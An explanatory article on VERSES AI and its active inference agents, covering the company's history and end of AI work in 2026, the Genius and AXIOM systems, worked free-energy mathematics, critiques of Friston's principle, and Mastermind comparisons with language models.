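# Active inference and the free energy principle as the technical foundation of VERSES AI

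## What was VERSES AI, and what did it set out to build?

VERSES AI was a software company, with offices in Vancouver and Los Angeles, that tried to build artificial agents based on active inference. In this theory from neuroscience, perception, learning and action all serve to minimize one mathematical quantity, free energy. Active inference grew out of the free energy principle of Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London who became the company's chief scientist. VERSES expected such agents to learn from less data than the neural networks behind most current AI, report how uncertain they were, and keep adapting as they worked. On 18 June 2026, the company announced that it was ending its AI research and development.

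### Two ways to build a learning machine

An active inference agent needs a generative model, a probabilistic model of how hidden causes produce what the agent observes. VERSES's *Building a POMDP model from scratch*, a tutorial for customers, explains the idea with rain and wet grass. The agent sees only the lawn, not the weather. Its model contains a prior belief (the probability of rain before the agent looks at the grass) and a likelihood (the probability of wet grass if it rained and if it did not).

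Bayes' rule combines the two. In words, the probability of a cause after an observation is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability that this cause would produce that observation. In symbols:

P(rain | wet) = P(wet | rain) × P(rain) / P(wet)

Suppose it rains on 200 nights out of 1,000, rain leaves the grass wet nine times in ten, and dew or a sprinkler wets it on one dry night in ten. Then 180 rainy nights and 80 dry ones end with wet grass. Someone who finds the lawn wet should put the chance of rain at 180 out of 260, or about 69 percent, up from 20 percent. Because the answer is a probability, it shows how uncertain the conclusion is, and anyone can trace it back to the numbers used to calculate it. In *Probabilistic modeling*, another page of its documentation, VERSES compared this reasoning to that of a doctor who works back from symptoms to the most likely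 disease.

A neural network instead stores what it has learned in adjustable numbers called weights. It is a long chain of units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple curve. The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first. Gradient descent improves them by measuring the error in the output, working out whether a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower that error, and moving each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate these effects, layer by layer from the output back to the input. After many rounds of adjustment the network can be very accurate, but usually no single weight can be labelled "rain".

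A large language model is a neural network with billions of weights that learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. This later training often includes reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a reward for good results, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to the reward. Deep reinforcement learning applies this method to a neural network. It tends to need a very large number of tries, because it is hard to tell from a single score at the end of a game which of several hundred moves led to it.

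In *Smarter by Nature*, a page about its research, VERSES granted that backpropagation had produced superhuman performance on many tasks, but blamed the field's reliance on it for systems that don't measure uncertainty, need many samples, are sensitive to noise, and depend on particular hardware. The company argued that brains have none of these problems, and that many brain scientists regard the brain as an engine for Bayesian inference, so it would build machines that work the same way. This argument has a gap, because a theory can describe brains well and still be very hard to run on a computer. In its July 2025 letter to shareholders, VERSES acknowledged that people had generally thought it impossible to scale these methods up in software, and offered its own systems as the reply.

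### From the white paper to AXIOM

Gabriel René and Dan Mapes founded the company, with René as chief executive. VERSES announced on 1 December 2022 that Friston had joined as chief scientist, and in December 2024 it extended his exclusive contract for several years.

The research programme started from a white paper, *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*. According to VERSES's later summary, the paper treats intelligence as active inference, in which agents constantly update their models of the world and coordinate to reduce uncertainty. On this view, intelligence belongs more to a network of agents than to any one large model. In its release about the paper, VERSES complained that conventional AI was too narrow. Its example was that a model for traffic congestion could not find medical problems in X-rays, though general-purpose models have since made that example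 outdated.

*Smarter by Nature* describes the ambition as a series of levels. A "sentient" agent responds to its surroundings in real time and plans based on the consequences of its actions. A "sophisticated" agent also considers what it would learn from an action, and VERSES equated this level with artificial general intelligence. A "sympathetic" agent can take the point of view of people and other machines. VERSES expected "shared" intelligence to emerge when many such agents worked with humans.

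Agents need a common format to share what they know. VERSES led the work on one, the Spatial Web standards, which consist of a modeling language called HSML and a transaction protocol called HSTP. The standards board of the IEEE, an engineering association, approved them on 28 May 2025. A patent that VERSES filed, *Method and system for specifying an active inference based agent using natural language* (Petersen, Heins and colleagues, 2025), describes a system in which a language model translates a user's plain description into HSML. Separate active inference software then scores the possible courses of action. In December 2023 the company published an open letter inviting OpenAI to help it, citing the promise in OpenAI's charter to assist a safety-conscious project that came close to building general intelligence before OpenAI did.

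Several technical papers followed the white paper. *From Pixels to Planning* introduced renormalized generative models, which learn a hierarchy that runs from raw images up to plans. Another paper presented a method for reconstructing three-dimensional scenes while tracking how uncertain each part is, and a robotics paper combined perception and planning in a mobile robot that rearranges objects. The best-known result came from AXIOM, a game-playing agent that VERSES built from Bayesian mixture models without neural networks. In June 2025, it outscored a leading deep reinforcement learning agent on the company's own set of simple arcade games.

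### How much active inference was in Genius?

VERSES's commercial product was Genius, a platform for building agents. VERSES's *Form 10-Q* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator for the last quarter of 2025, dates a private trial version to early 2024 and a public one to the second half of 2024. VERSES announced the commercial launch on 30 April 2025. According to the filing, the software was based on active inference, which VERSES had "configured to create a proprietary process".

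The company made a narrower claim to its users. VERSES's *Genius documentation and tutorials (Darwin release)*, for the spring 2025 version, describes Genius as "a Bayesian inference reasoning engine powered by active inference technology". A user draws a network of variables, or has the software learn its probabilities from a spreadsheet, and then asks questions like those in the wet lawn example. Genius uses active inference when the user wants it to choose actions, which the documentation describes as optional.

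Choosing actions required a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model in which a hidden state changes over time, the agent's actions can influence that state, and the latest state contains everything that matters for predicting the next. VERSES's *Active inference* describes a cycle in which the agent receives an observation, infers the hidden state, ranks its possible actions, selects the best, carries it out if it has the means to, and updates its probabilities. The user states the goal as a preference for certain observations. In the rain tutorial, an agent whose goal is rain has a value of 6 for rain and −8 for no rain. Genius converts these values into probabilities, which works out at more than 99.9999 percent for rain. The agent then favours actions whose expected results fit those probabilities, along with actions that would give it useful information.

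Everything else in Genius was a tool for Bayesian networks, which Judea Pearl and other researchers developed in the 1980s and which do not depend on active inference. The examples for medical diagnosis and insurance used these networks. VERSES also connected perception to the theory, since its agents estimate the hidden state by variational inference, which minimizes variational free energy. But variational inference is a common statistical technique, and most people who use it are not committed to Friston's principle. The choice of actions was the distinctive part, but it was less finished. According to VERSES's *What's new in the Genius Darwin release?* (2025), agents with a POMDP learned continuously by default, but planning several steps ahead worked only for users who wrote code with the Python kit. A note on VERSES's product page, *Modeling & Validation Tooling*, restricts the no-code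 editor to Bayesian networks.

Genius was also limited in the size and kind of problem it could handle. VERSES's *Is Genius right for me?* steered users to discrete Bayesian networks and POMDPs, and listed continuous networks and several standard models of change over time as not yet supported. Users first had to sort continuous values, such as temperatures or prices, into bins such as "low" and "high". VERSES's *Frequently asked questions, tips and tricks* recommends at most 15 variables when learning from data, at most 25 categories per variable, and fewer than eight arrows pointing into any variable.

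Much of that advice follows from how quickly probability tables grow. A plain table needs a row for every combination of causes, so seven yes-or-no causes need 128 rows, while seven causes with 25 categories each need about 6.1 billion. A model that people can read in full therefore has to be fairly small, unless someone finds a more compact way to write it. Neural networks don't use readable tables, which lets them scale further.

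### Did AXIOM ship?

VERSES made conflicting statements about whether AXIOM became part of the product. In its June 2025 newsletter, the company promised that AXIOM "will be integrated", and Friston wrote in the same issue that the principles behind AXIOM were also going into Genius. In the next month's shareholder letter, VERSES presented AXIOM and Genius as separate proofs that the approach worked. Later, it called Genius a "product suite powered by AXIOM" in a release that appeared as The Fly's *VERSES announces third party recognition for digital brain*, and in its research summary it described the capabilities from its whole line of papers as "now embodied" in Genius.

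AXIOM most likely remained a research system, and customers received software based on related ideas. The product documents do not show that Genius contained AXIOM. In November 2025, VERSES wrote on its product page that it had built its demonstration on Mastermind, a code-breaking game, with Genius, and that its other video game results came from methods related to the technology in Genius. The overview of Genius in the Form 10-Q does not mention AXIOM, and VERSES's webinar slides of February 2026 put AXIOM under "fundamental science". AXIOM also tracks objects at continuous positions on a screen, while the spring 2025 version of Genius accepted only discrete categories, though a later version could have removed that limit.

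### The end of the AI work

The company aimed its sales at financial institutions and asset managers with more than $100 million under management. Genius was meant to project risks and returns for them over several years. In the last quarter of 2025, VERSES had revenue of $417,932, with $385,250 from one Genius customer and $32,682 from platform subscriptions. Research and development cost $3.3 million that quarter, about eight times the revenue. At the end of December, VERSES had $67,954 in cash and a provision of $9.6 million for a legal award to a former contractor. In January 2026 it borrowed $75,000 and then $25,000 from an individual lender at 15 percent interest.

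Efficient algorithms did little to solve this problem. James Christodoulou, the chief financial officer, told investors in February 2026 that VERSES did not need the costly computing hardware of other AI companies, on a call published with VERSES's *Form 8-K* (2026). But staff made up 85 percent of its research spending, so the company had to cut staff to save money. The average headcount fell from 86 in mid-2025 to 59 in the last quarter, and Christodoulou expected 21 for the first quarter of 2026.

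René and Mapes had already resigned on 8 February 2026, for personal reasons according to the VERSES release of 10 February. David Scott, a board member who had worked at Amazon Web Services and Twitter, became interim chief executive. VERSES still hoped for a licensing deal in April, and announced on 27 April that a firm called Prodigii AI would license Genius, with projected revenue of up to $10 million.

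Less than two months later, VERSES cancelled that agreement and gave up AI. The board cited limited capital, conditions in the capital markets, "the state of our product development", and the time it would take to reach the market and earn revenue. These were business reasons, and the board did not judge active inference as a theory, although it did concede that the product was not ready. Scott said that four months of attempts to raise money, merge or sell assets had failed. VERSES also ended its relationship with "the major global investment firm", as it had called its most prominent Genius customer a year earlier.

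Friston resigned at the same time, and the company gave no reason. James Hendrickson, the president, and Hari Thiruvengada, the chief technology officer, left after disagreements with the board over matters including unpaid wages. In its statement, the company said it intended to look for other business opportunities but gave no plan for the code, the patents or the remaining researchers. On 19 June, the day after the announcement, the Cboe Canada exchange suspended trading in the shares and opened a 90-day review of the listing, according to Stockwatch's *Verses AI suspended by Cboe* (2026). At the last share price, the company was worth about 3.7 million Canadian dollars.

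## How does an active inference agent form beliefs and choose actions?

An active inference agent scores its beliefs about the present with a number called variational free energy, and its possible actions with a related number called expected free energy. Friston's free energy principle is the much broader claim that any system that persists can be described as minimizing variational free energy. A living cell, for instance, stays within a narrow range of temperatures and salt levels. Conditions outside that range are surprising in the sense that living cells are rarely found in them, so the cell looks as if it acts to avoid surprise.

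Active inference is narrower than the free energy principle because it is a theory of agents. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) sets out several premises, including that an agent persists only if it keeps what it senses within viable limits, and that its internal states amount to a model of its surroundings. The theory still leaves many choices to the engineer who writes the algorithm. Some algorithms keep a record of the agent's past actions, while others require the agent to infer them from its observations. In the paper's two navigation tasks, agents without the record could perform about as well as agents with it. Results for a single algorithm are therefore weak evidence about active inference as a theory, and even weaker evidence about the free energy principle.

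### Updating a belief

Suppose that food is on the left or the right with equal odds, and a cue points to the correct side 90 percent of the time. The cue points left. The agent's generative model gives a probability p(o, s) to each combination of the hidden state s (where the food is) and the observation o (where the cue points). The agent also has a current belief about the food, q(s). Variational free energy compares the two:

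F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and E_q is an average over the possible states, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. By the rules of probability, p(o, s) equals p(s | o) × p(o). The first factor is the exact posterior, the belief that Bayes' rule would give after the observation, and the second is the probability of the observation itself. Substituting them splits F in two:

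F = −ln p(o) + E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(s | o)]

The term −ln p(o) is the surprise. The rest is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution, here the agent's belief, is from another, the exact posterior. It is zero when the two match and otherwise positive, so F can't fall below the surprise.

In the example, the cue was equally likely to point either way, so the surprise is −ln 0.5, or 0.693 nats. (A nat is the natural-logarithm version of a bit, and 0.693 nats make one bit.) The model gives a probability of 0.45 to "food left, cue left" and 0.05 to "food right, cue left". If the agent ignores the cue and keeps its 50/50 belief, its free energy is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.45) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.05), or 1.204 nats. Changing the belief to 90/10 in favor of left lowers the free energy to 0.693 nats, which equals the surprise. A belief stronger than 90/10 raises it again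 because it is more confident than the model and the cue justify.

| Belief (left/right) | Surprise | Gap from exact posterior | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.511 | 1.204 |
| 90/10 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 99/1 | 0.693 | 0.071 | 0.764 |

*Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) explains that the name of this quantity comes from an analogy with physics; the quantity itself is not a physical energy.

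With only two possible states, Bayes' rule gives the answer directly. Free energy becomes useful when the exact answer is too hard to compute. In *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, the engineer Bert de Vries (2026) gives the example of a model with 80 unknown parameters that can each take ten values, for which Bayes' rule requires a sum over 10^80 terms. An algorithm can instead search a simple family of beliefs for the one with the lowest F, which it can calculate without knowing the exact posterior. The best belief in that family may still differ from the exact posterior.

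By changing its beliefs, the agent can only close the gap between free energy and surprise. To lower the surprise itself, it has to improve its model or change what it observes.

### Choosing an action

An agent that plans ahead doesn't know what it will observe, so it has to average over the observations that it expects. Expected free energy scores each possible action a as follows:

G(a) = −(expected information gain + expected log preference)

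Information gain is the divergence between the agent's belief after an observation and its belief before it. Preferences are expressed as probabilities, as in the rain tutorial for Genius, so a preferred outcome has a high probability and therefore a high log probability. The agent favours the action with the lowest expected free energy, G.

Before the agent sees the cue, its belief is 50/50. Whichever way the cue points, seeing it will move that belief to 90/10 in favour of one side. The information gain is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.368 nats, so the agent looks only if the resulting loss in preferred outcomes is smaller than that. If looking delays the meal, and the agent's preferences make a prompt meal 1.3 times as probable as a delayed one, the loss is ln 1.3, or 0.262 nats, and the agent looks. If they make it 1.6 times as probable, the loss is 0.470 nats, and the agent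 picks a side without looking.

A perfectly reliable cue would provide an information gain of 0.693 nats. If the agent knows that a cue is right only half the time, the gain would be zero, even though the cue's direction is unpredictable. The score therefore doesn't favor observations just because they are noisy. AXIOM planned with a score of this kind, and VERSES also tested a version without the information gain term.

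### Learning the model

So far, the agent has known how reliable the cue is. In practice, it may have to learn this, and may not know which things in its world are cues. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) uses "inference" only for estimating hidden states, "learning" for estimating a model's parameters, and "selection" for choosing its structure.

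An agent can learn parameters simply by keeping a tally. If it has seen the cue point to the right place nine times and the wrong place once, it estimates the cue's reliability at 90 percent. One more success raises the estimate to ten out of eleven, or 91 percent. With a tally of 900 to 100, the estimate is also 90 percent, but another success hardly changes it. The tallies, which are the counts of a Dirichlet distribution, record both an estimate and how much experience supports it. The agent updates them by addition, without gradient descent. Expected free energy also takes into account the information the agent expects to gain about parameters, which favors trying an unfamiliar cue.

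The structure of a model is the set of variables in it and the links between them. An agent can start with an almost empty model and add to it. *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that did this for a small arcade game, adding parts only when the known causes of past observations could not explain a new one. An agent can also start with too large a model and remove parts, which is called Bayesian model reduction. Suppose a lamp sometimes flashes near the food. If the agent's tallies show that the lamp flashes equally often wherever the food is, a model with no link between food and lamp explains the data about as well with fewer parameters, so the agent drops the link. This method is fast because the agent calculates the evidence for the simpler model from its existing beliefs about the larger one, without going through the data again.

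*Active inference and artificial reasoning* also rewards the agent for observations that would help it decide between rival structures. In the test, a simulated agent looked at coloured balls one at a time to discover the rule that determined the correct choice. The agent already had a model of the game and lacked only the rule. Friston and colleagues call the method a partial solution to the problem of discovering rules from scratch.

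An agent can also reuse structure from one problem in the next. In *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience*, Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues (2026) simulated a task from rodent research. An animal visits four places in a maze in a fixed order, and the places change from one block of trials to the next. Their agent stored the cycle of four goals separately from the locations, so in a new block it only had to learn where each goal was. It did better than agents without this separation, including some that had trained on more data. But every agent started with a map of the maze, each block lasted 10,000 steps, and the comparison agents were either similar active inference agents or one that picked goals at random. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can reuse structure, but it doesn't compare active inference with neural networks.

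### Does the principle predict anything?

The free energy principle applies to a system only if it can be separated from its surroundings. Friston defines this separation with a Markov blanket, a set of boundary states between the inside and the outside. In a cell, the membrane is the Markov blanket. If the exact state of the membrane is known, the state of the interior gives no further information about the outside, and vice versa.

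De Vries explains what follows if the system and its surroundings change according to fixed laws plus random noise, the probability of finding them in any given state stays constant over time, and a Markov blanket exists. The system's internal and active states then tend to move toward more probable configurations, which means toward lower surprise. The last step is to interpret the internal states as encoding a belief about the outside world. De Vries says that the dynamics do not require this interpretation.

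Critics have concentrated on that step. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray--Scott Spots?* (2026) recounts an objection from 2021 known as the "Markov blanket trick". If one may draw a blanket around a system after the fact, one can redescribe any behaviour as inference, which makes the claim hard to falsify. For example, one could say that a stone estimates the weather because its inside warms and cools with the weather through its surface, and a description that also fits stones doesn't explain what is special about brains.

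Friston has replied that the principle is a mathematical construct, so falsifiability is not clearly a goal for it, according to *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026). In *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning*, Friston and colleagues call it a "somewhat tautological description of self-organisation" that engineers can put to practical use. This is a fair answer to the charge that the principle is unscientific, since experiments aren't expected to refute mathematics such as calculus. But it also means the principle gives no reason to expect a machine based on it to learn faster than other machines.

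People can still test whether a particular system meets the assumptions. In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead (2025) list the main doubts: many systems seem to have several Markov blankets at once, and the idea fits poorly with things that exchange matter with their surroundings, as every organism does. They answer that a newer version of the mathematics, which assigns probabilities to whole paths through time instead of steady states, removes several of these problems and allows boundaries to move.

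In a similar earlier dispute, Aguilera, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley published a technical critique of the principle in linear systems. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) replied in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* that its results were accurate but did not undermine the principle. Friston and colleagues do accept some limits, noting that nobody has established a comparable description for certain reaction–diffusion systems, in which chemicals spread and react to form patterns. In October 2026, *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray--Scott Spots?*, a paper on such patterns, found that direct tests of the blanket condition in complex, organism-like systems were still largely missing.

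Most of this matters less for an artificial agent, because the programmer decides which variables hold its beliefs, so nobody has to interpret its internal states as beliefs afterwards.

### Does expected free energy follow from the principle?

Even someone who accepts the principle might doubt that it leads to expected free energy. The usual argument is that if agents minimize free energy now, they must also expect to minimize it later, so they will choose the actions with the lowest expected free energy. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, checked this by writing out what the free energy of a future moment would be. (Tschantz and Buckley later co-wrote the AXIOM paper.)

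The natural extension of F to future observations makes the beliefs depend on a plan and averages over the observations that the agent expects. The result is an upper bound on expected surprise, as desired. But it equals expected free energy plus the expected information gain, which cancels the credit for information. In the cue example, the 0.368 nats in favour of looking disappear, and the agent would give up nothing to see the cue. The two formulas differ in a single term, where the natural extension uses the belief that the agent would hold after the future observation and expected free energy uses the belief that it would hold before.

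Millidge and colleagues concluded that the information term in expected free energy is "present by construction" and does not come from minimizing free energy into the future. They didn't dispute that the term is useful, but they proposed a different objective, the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the future it wants. This objective also rewards information and has a clearer rationale.

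Defenders have since tried to supply the missing step. One derivation from physics assumes a "precise agent", whose future actions and observations are equally unpredictable. Wei, writing at VERSES, says in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) that it remains open whether real environments satisfy this assumption. De Vries uses the related idea that an agent made of many smaller agents will respond almost deterministically to what it senses because the random fluctuations average out.

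A second defence changes the agent's model rather than the formula for free energy. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, add "epistemic priors" to the model. These make an action more probable in advance if it keeps many future states open, and make a state more probable if observations there would be clear or would help the agent learn its model's parameters. Minimizing ordinary variational free energy in this enlarged model gives expected free energy, plus a penalty for plans that depart from what the model predicts.

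Nuijten and colleagues tested the idea in a maze much like the cue example, with a reward in one of two arms and a cue showing which. Over 200 episodes, the agent with the extra priors visited the cue every time and always found the reward. Without them, it never visited the cue and found the reward about half the time. In a larger test, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It succeeded in 89 percent of episodes with the priors, and a version without them but with a standard correction for planning did equally well. Nuijten and colleagues explain that the agent sees the key and door as it moves around anyway, so it had little to gain from a separate search for information.

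This improves the theory because perception and planning now minimize the same quantity. But the agent's information-seeking comes from the extra priors, and when the researchers removed them, the agent stopped looking at the cue. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026), which extends the method to learning a model's parameters, describes the approach this way: "we keep the objective and change the model". A designer who wants an agent to seek information still has to build that behavior in.

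### How does it relate to maximizing reward?

An agent that cares only about reward also has a reason to look at the cue. Looking raises its chance of finding the food from 50 to 90 percent, so it is worth 0.4 times the value of the food. A Bayes-optimal agent, which fully accounts for how future observations will change its beliefs and actions, values the cue correctly without a separate term for information.

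Wei compared expected free energy with this ideal. In its standard form, expected free energy scores fixed sequences of actions, as if the agent could not react to what it learns. An agent that follows the plan "look at the cue, then go left" finds the food only half the time, so looking at the cue seems to add no reward. The information gain partly makes up for this. Wei proved that, under certain assumptions, adding it lowers the upper limit on how much reward the agent loses compared with the ideal. One assumption is that every step offers at least two nats of information. The cue settles a question with two possible answers, which provides at most 0.693 nats, so the proof doesn't cover this example.

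Information gain is also a rough substitute for a cue's real value, which depends on how much finding the food is worth to the agent. If finding the food is worth 5 nats of preference, the cue is worth 2 nats, but the agent will give up no more than 0.368 nats for it. If the food is worth only 0.1 nats, the cue is worth 0.04 nats, and the agent may give up about nine times that much. Wei warns of this second error, in which collecting information distracts the agent from its task.

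A newer version called sophisticated inference works out what the agent would do after each possible observation. It therefore counts the true value of the cue, but it also adds the information gain, so the agent may check the cue too often. The designer can correct this by scaling up the preferences, which makes the information gain smaller in comparison. In the limit, the agent maximizes reward alone. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) reached a compatible result in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*. When preferences are sharp enough, the standard scheme maximizes reward only one step ahead, while sophisticated inference does so over any finite number of steps, provided its inferences are exact.

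The difference appeared in another maze from Nuijten and colleagues, where chance affected the agent's movements and a good plan had to adapt. The standard planner visited the cue in 66 percent of episodes and reached the best goal in 61 percent. Sophisticated inference visited the cue in every episode and reached the best goal in 94 percent, while the version with epistemic priors reached the best goal every time.

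De Vries argues that active inference still has an advantage over reinforcement learning, because an agent's preferences are part of its model and it can learn them from experience, whereas a person has to design a reward function. Wei's analysis makes this advantage look smaller, since somebody has to set the balance between satisfying preferences and gathering information, and a poor balance causes much the same trouble as a poor reward function. De Vries also accepts that reinforcement learning can represent uncertainty and support exploration, though often through added components. He calls the engineering case for active inference "largely unvalidated", because researchers have demonstrated most of its claimed benefits only in small experiments.

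## How did VERSES contrast its approach with deep learning and language models?

VERSES's main criticisms of mainstream AI were that it needs too much data and computing power, that people can't read its reasoning, and that it stops learning when training ends. VERSES (2026) made this case most fully in an investor webinar on 19 May 2026, a month before it gave up AI. James Hendrickson, the company's president, described a language model as a line from training to frozen weights, then to a prompt and an answer. He described active inference as a loop in which an agent senses, estimates, predicts, chooses and updates its beliefs.

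### Learning from less data

Hendrickson argued that someone who is five times as good at a job doesn't need a brain five times as big, so intelligence shouldn't require ever larger models. VERSES wanted to replace mass training with core priors (assumptions built into a model before it learns) and a search for informative data.

Core priors reduce the amount of data a program needs. Suppose a ball in a simple video game can be anywhere on a 64-by-64 grid. A program that treats each position as a separate case has 4,096 cases to learn. If the program assumes that the ball is a single object with a position and a speed, it can predict the ball's path from a few frames and apply what it learns in one corner to the others. Neural networks have some built-in structure too. Many image-processing networks, for example, apply the same pattern detector everywhere in the picture. The disagreement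 is therefore about how much structure people should build in and how much a system should learn.

VERSES published extracts from a conversation at a 2025 active inference workshop between Friston and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of deep learning. Marcus complained that machine learning researchers had a "violent aversion" to building in structure from the start, and he credited VERSES with not sharing it. He also backed Friston's plan to decide from first principles what cognition should include, such as agency and representations of uncertainty. In these extracts, Marcus endorsed a research strategy but did not point to any test in which it had worked better.

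Some evidence that built-in structure saves computation comes from outside active inference. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program without neural networks for ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. The program uses built-in knowledge of common patterns to guide its search for short rules that reproduce the examples. It solved 13.33 percent of the public puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 of computing per puzzle. When Case and Danger combined it with the neural network that had led the previous year's contest, the combined system scored 31.53 percent on the contest leaderboard. The built-in knowledge made the program very cheap to run, but the program failed to solve most of the puzzles, and Case and Danger don't recommend a return to AI without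 neural networks.

The main difficulty with core priors is that somebody has to know which assumptions to write down. Continuous motion is a good assumption for an arcade game, but nobody has a comparable list for recognizing an unfair contract or a joke. A language model learns a usable sense of both from text. VERSES's own patent relies on a language model to interpret what users write.

### Does curiosity require uncertainty?

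In VERSES's *Karl's Corner* (2025), an interview series, Friston said that an efficient agent has to quantify and store its uncertainty. VERSES (2025) summarized his view of curiosity with the example of a robot exploring a city. If the robot relied on conventional machine learning, it wouldn't realize it was lost, so it wouldn't look for information about where it was. This fits the mathematics of information gain, because an agent that is already certain expects to learn nothing.

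The argument is sound for an agent that chooses actions by information gain, but it doesn't show that neural networks lack uncertainty. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so Hendrickson was wrong to say that such a system has "no room for uncertainty". This kind of uncertainty is limited, though, because the probability of a word can differ from the probability that a statement is true.

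Agents can also explore for other reasons. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared adults, children and AI agents in a game similar to Minecraft, using three common measures of exploration: the variety of situations a player visits, information gain, and the player's influence over the environment. All three correlated with human progress in the game, but in children information gain correlated less strongly than the other two.

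Mylonas and Moreno Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, simulated agents whose only goal was to make their future paths through the world as varied as possible. These agents had no preferences and no reward for gaining information. In small worlds with uncertain food sources, they switched between seeking food and exploring, while active inference agents mostly stayed near one source. Both kinds of agent kept track of their uncertainty, so the result is compatible with Friston's view that exploration requires doing so. But it shows that an agent can explore without a reward for gaining information, and that an agent with such a reward may explore little.

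Friston also said that language models lack agency because they don't control their next input. To be an agent, he argued, a language model would have to issue the prompts itself. This reasonably describes a chatbot that waits for questions, but it fits less well when a language model plays a game, because each move affects the model's next input.

### Reading the model

VERSES researchers set out the case for explainability in *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference* (Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues, 2023), whose authors included René and Friston. They point out that the factors in a generative model have explicit labels, so a user can see what each one contributes to a decision. They also propose an agent that can examine its own reasoning, using a model with three levels. The first level chooses actions. The second treats the first level's conclusions as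 data and controls what the agent pays attention to, and the third tracks where that attention is. A language model would then put the agent's beliefs and reasons into ordinary words.

Albarracin and colleagues proposed a design but reported no experiment. They cited an earlier simulated agent that could report its emotional states, but they did not test whether people understood the new system's explanations or made better decisions with them. They also expected the auditor to be "fluent in the operation of such models". Other users would depend on the language model, the kind of opaque system the design was supposed to avoid, and might not notice if its translation were fluent but wrong.

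Labels also help less as a model grows. A person can follow a diagram of 15 variables, but in a model with thousands, they might not see how several hundred variables produced a decision, even if every variable had a clear name. Variables that an agent adds by itself have no names, so someone has to work out what each one represents, much as researchers do with the units of a neural network.

Even a variable that a person has named may not measure what its name suggests. Friston gave overall market confidence as one example of a slow-moving factor in finance. If confidence and interest rates moved together in the data, a variable labelled "confidence" might be tracking interest rates instead. The advantage is clearest in a small model whose variables a person has chosen and checked, because a user can then inspect and correct a particular probability.

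### Learning after training

In a newsletter, VERSES wrote of trained models, "They imitate, but they don't adapt." A language model's weights do normally stay fixed while people use it, but its behavior also depends on its context, the text it is currently working with. If a user explains the rules of an invented game, the model can follow them straight away without any change to its weights. Software can also save notes for later sessions and give the model tools for looking up facts or running programs. Learning in this way is still a form of adaptation, though it lasts only as long as the notes do.

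VERSES had a better argument about the cost of adapting this way. In *Genius Outperforms DeepSeek R1 in Code-Breaking Challenge, Mastermind*, the company objected that each new request to the model sent back all its earlier reasoning, and called this "a clever but expensive trick" to make up for the lack of a model that updates in real time. An agent with explicit beliefs can keep a short summary instead. In a guessing game, for example, it can cross off the answers that a clue rules out and then forget the clue.

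But continuous updating doesn't guarantee fast adaptation. Suppose an agent has seen a cue point the right way 900 times and the wrong way 100 times. Then the cue breaks and always points the wrong way. If the agent just adds to its tally, it needs 800 more failures before its estimate of the cue's reliability falls from 90 to 50 percent. The designer can make old evidence count for less, but has to choose how quickly the agent forgets or find a way for the agent to learn that rate.

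### The Mastermind tests

VERSES compared Genius with two language models at Mastermind, a game in which the player has to work out a secret row of four colored pegs. The pegs come in six colors, which can repeat, and each player had ten guesses. After each guess, the player learns how many pegs have the right color in the right place and how many have the right color in the wrong place.

In December 2024, VERSES tested Genius against o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, and reported the results in *Genius Outperforms OpenAI Model in Code-Breaking Challenge, "Mastermind"*. For a second comparison in February 2025, VERSES tested R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and reused Genius's figures from the first test.

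| | Genius | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games solved, out of 100 | 100 | 71 | 45 |
| Average guesses | 5.6 | 6.1 (solved games only) | 8.5 |
| Total time | 5 min 18 s | 12.5 hours | 26 hours |
| Total cost | about $0.05 | $263 | $38.94 |

The cost comparison is between VERSES's rough estimate for running Genius on a laptop and the commercial price of using the language models, but the gap in time and cost is so large that Genius was clearly the more efficient player.

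But Mastermind is a small logic problem. It has only 1,296 possible codes (6 × 6 × 6 × 6), and a computer can check every one against the clues. If the first guess is two red pegs and two blue ones, and nothing matches, the code contains neither color and only 256 possibilities remain. In *The Computer as Master Mind* (1977), the computer scientist Donald Knuth described a method that always picks the guess that would leave the fewest possible codes in the worst case. It solves every code in at most five guesses, fewer than Genius's average of 5.6.

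VERSES said that Genius also worked by narrowing down the set of valid codes. The tests therefore compared a specialized solver with general models that had to reason in words. In a report on its Atari experiments, VERSES acknowledged that any competent developer could write a program for such games and logic puzzles.

The tests exposed weaknesses in the language models. In one game R1 made the same guess five times after feedback showed it was wrong, and VERSES had to rewrite the instructions several times to get sensible play. But VERSES concluded that the o1-preview result exposed "inherent limitations" of language models, which is too strong a claim to base on an early model playing one game. A more informative test would have used a game whose rules were new to both systems.

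### ARC-AGI-3

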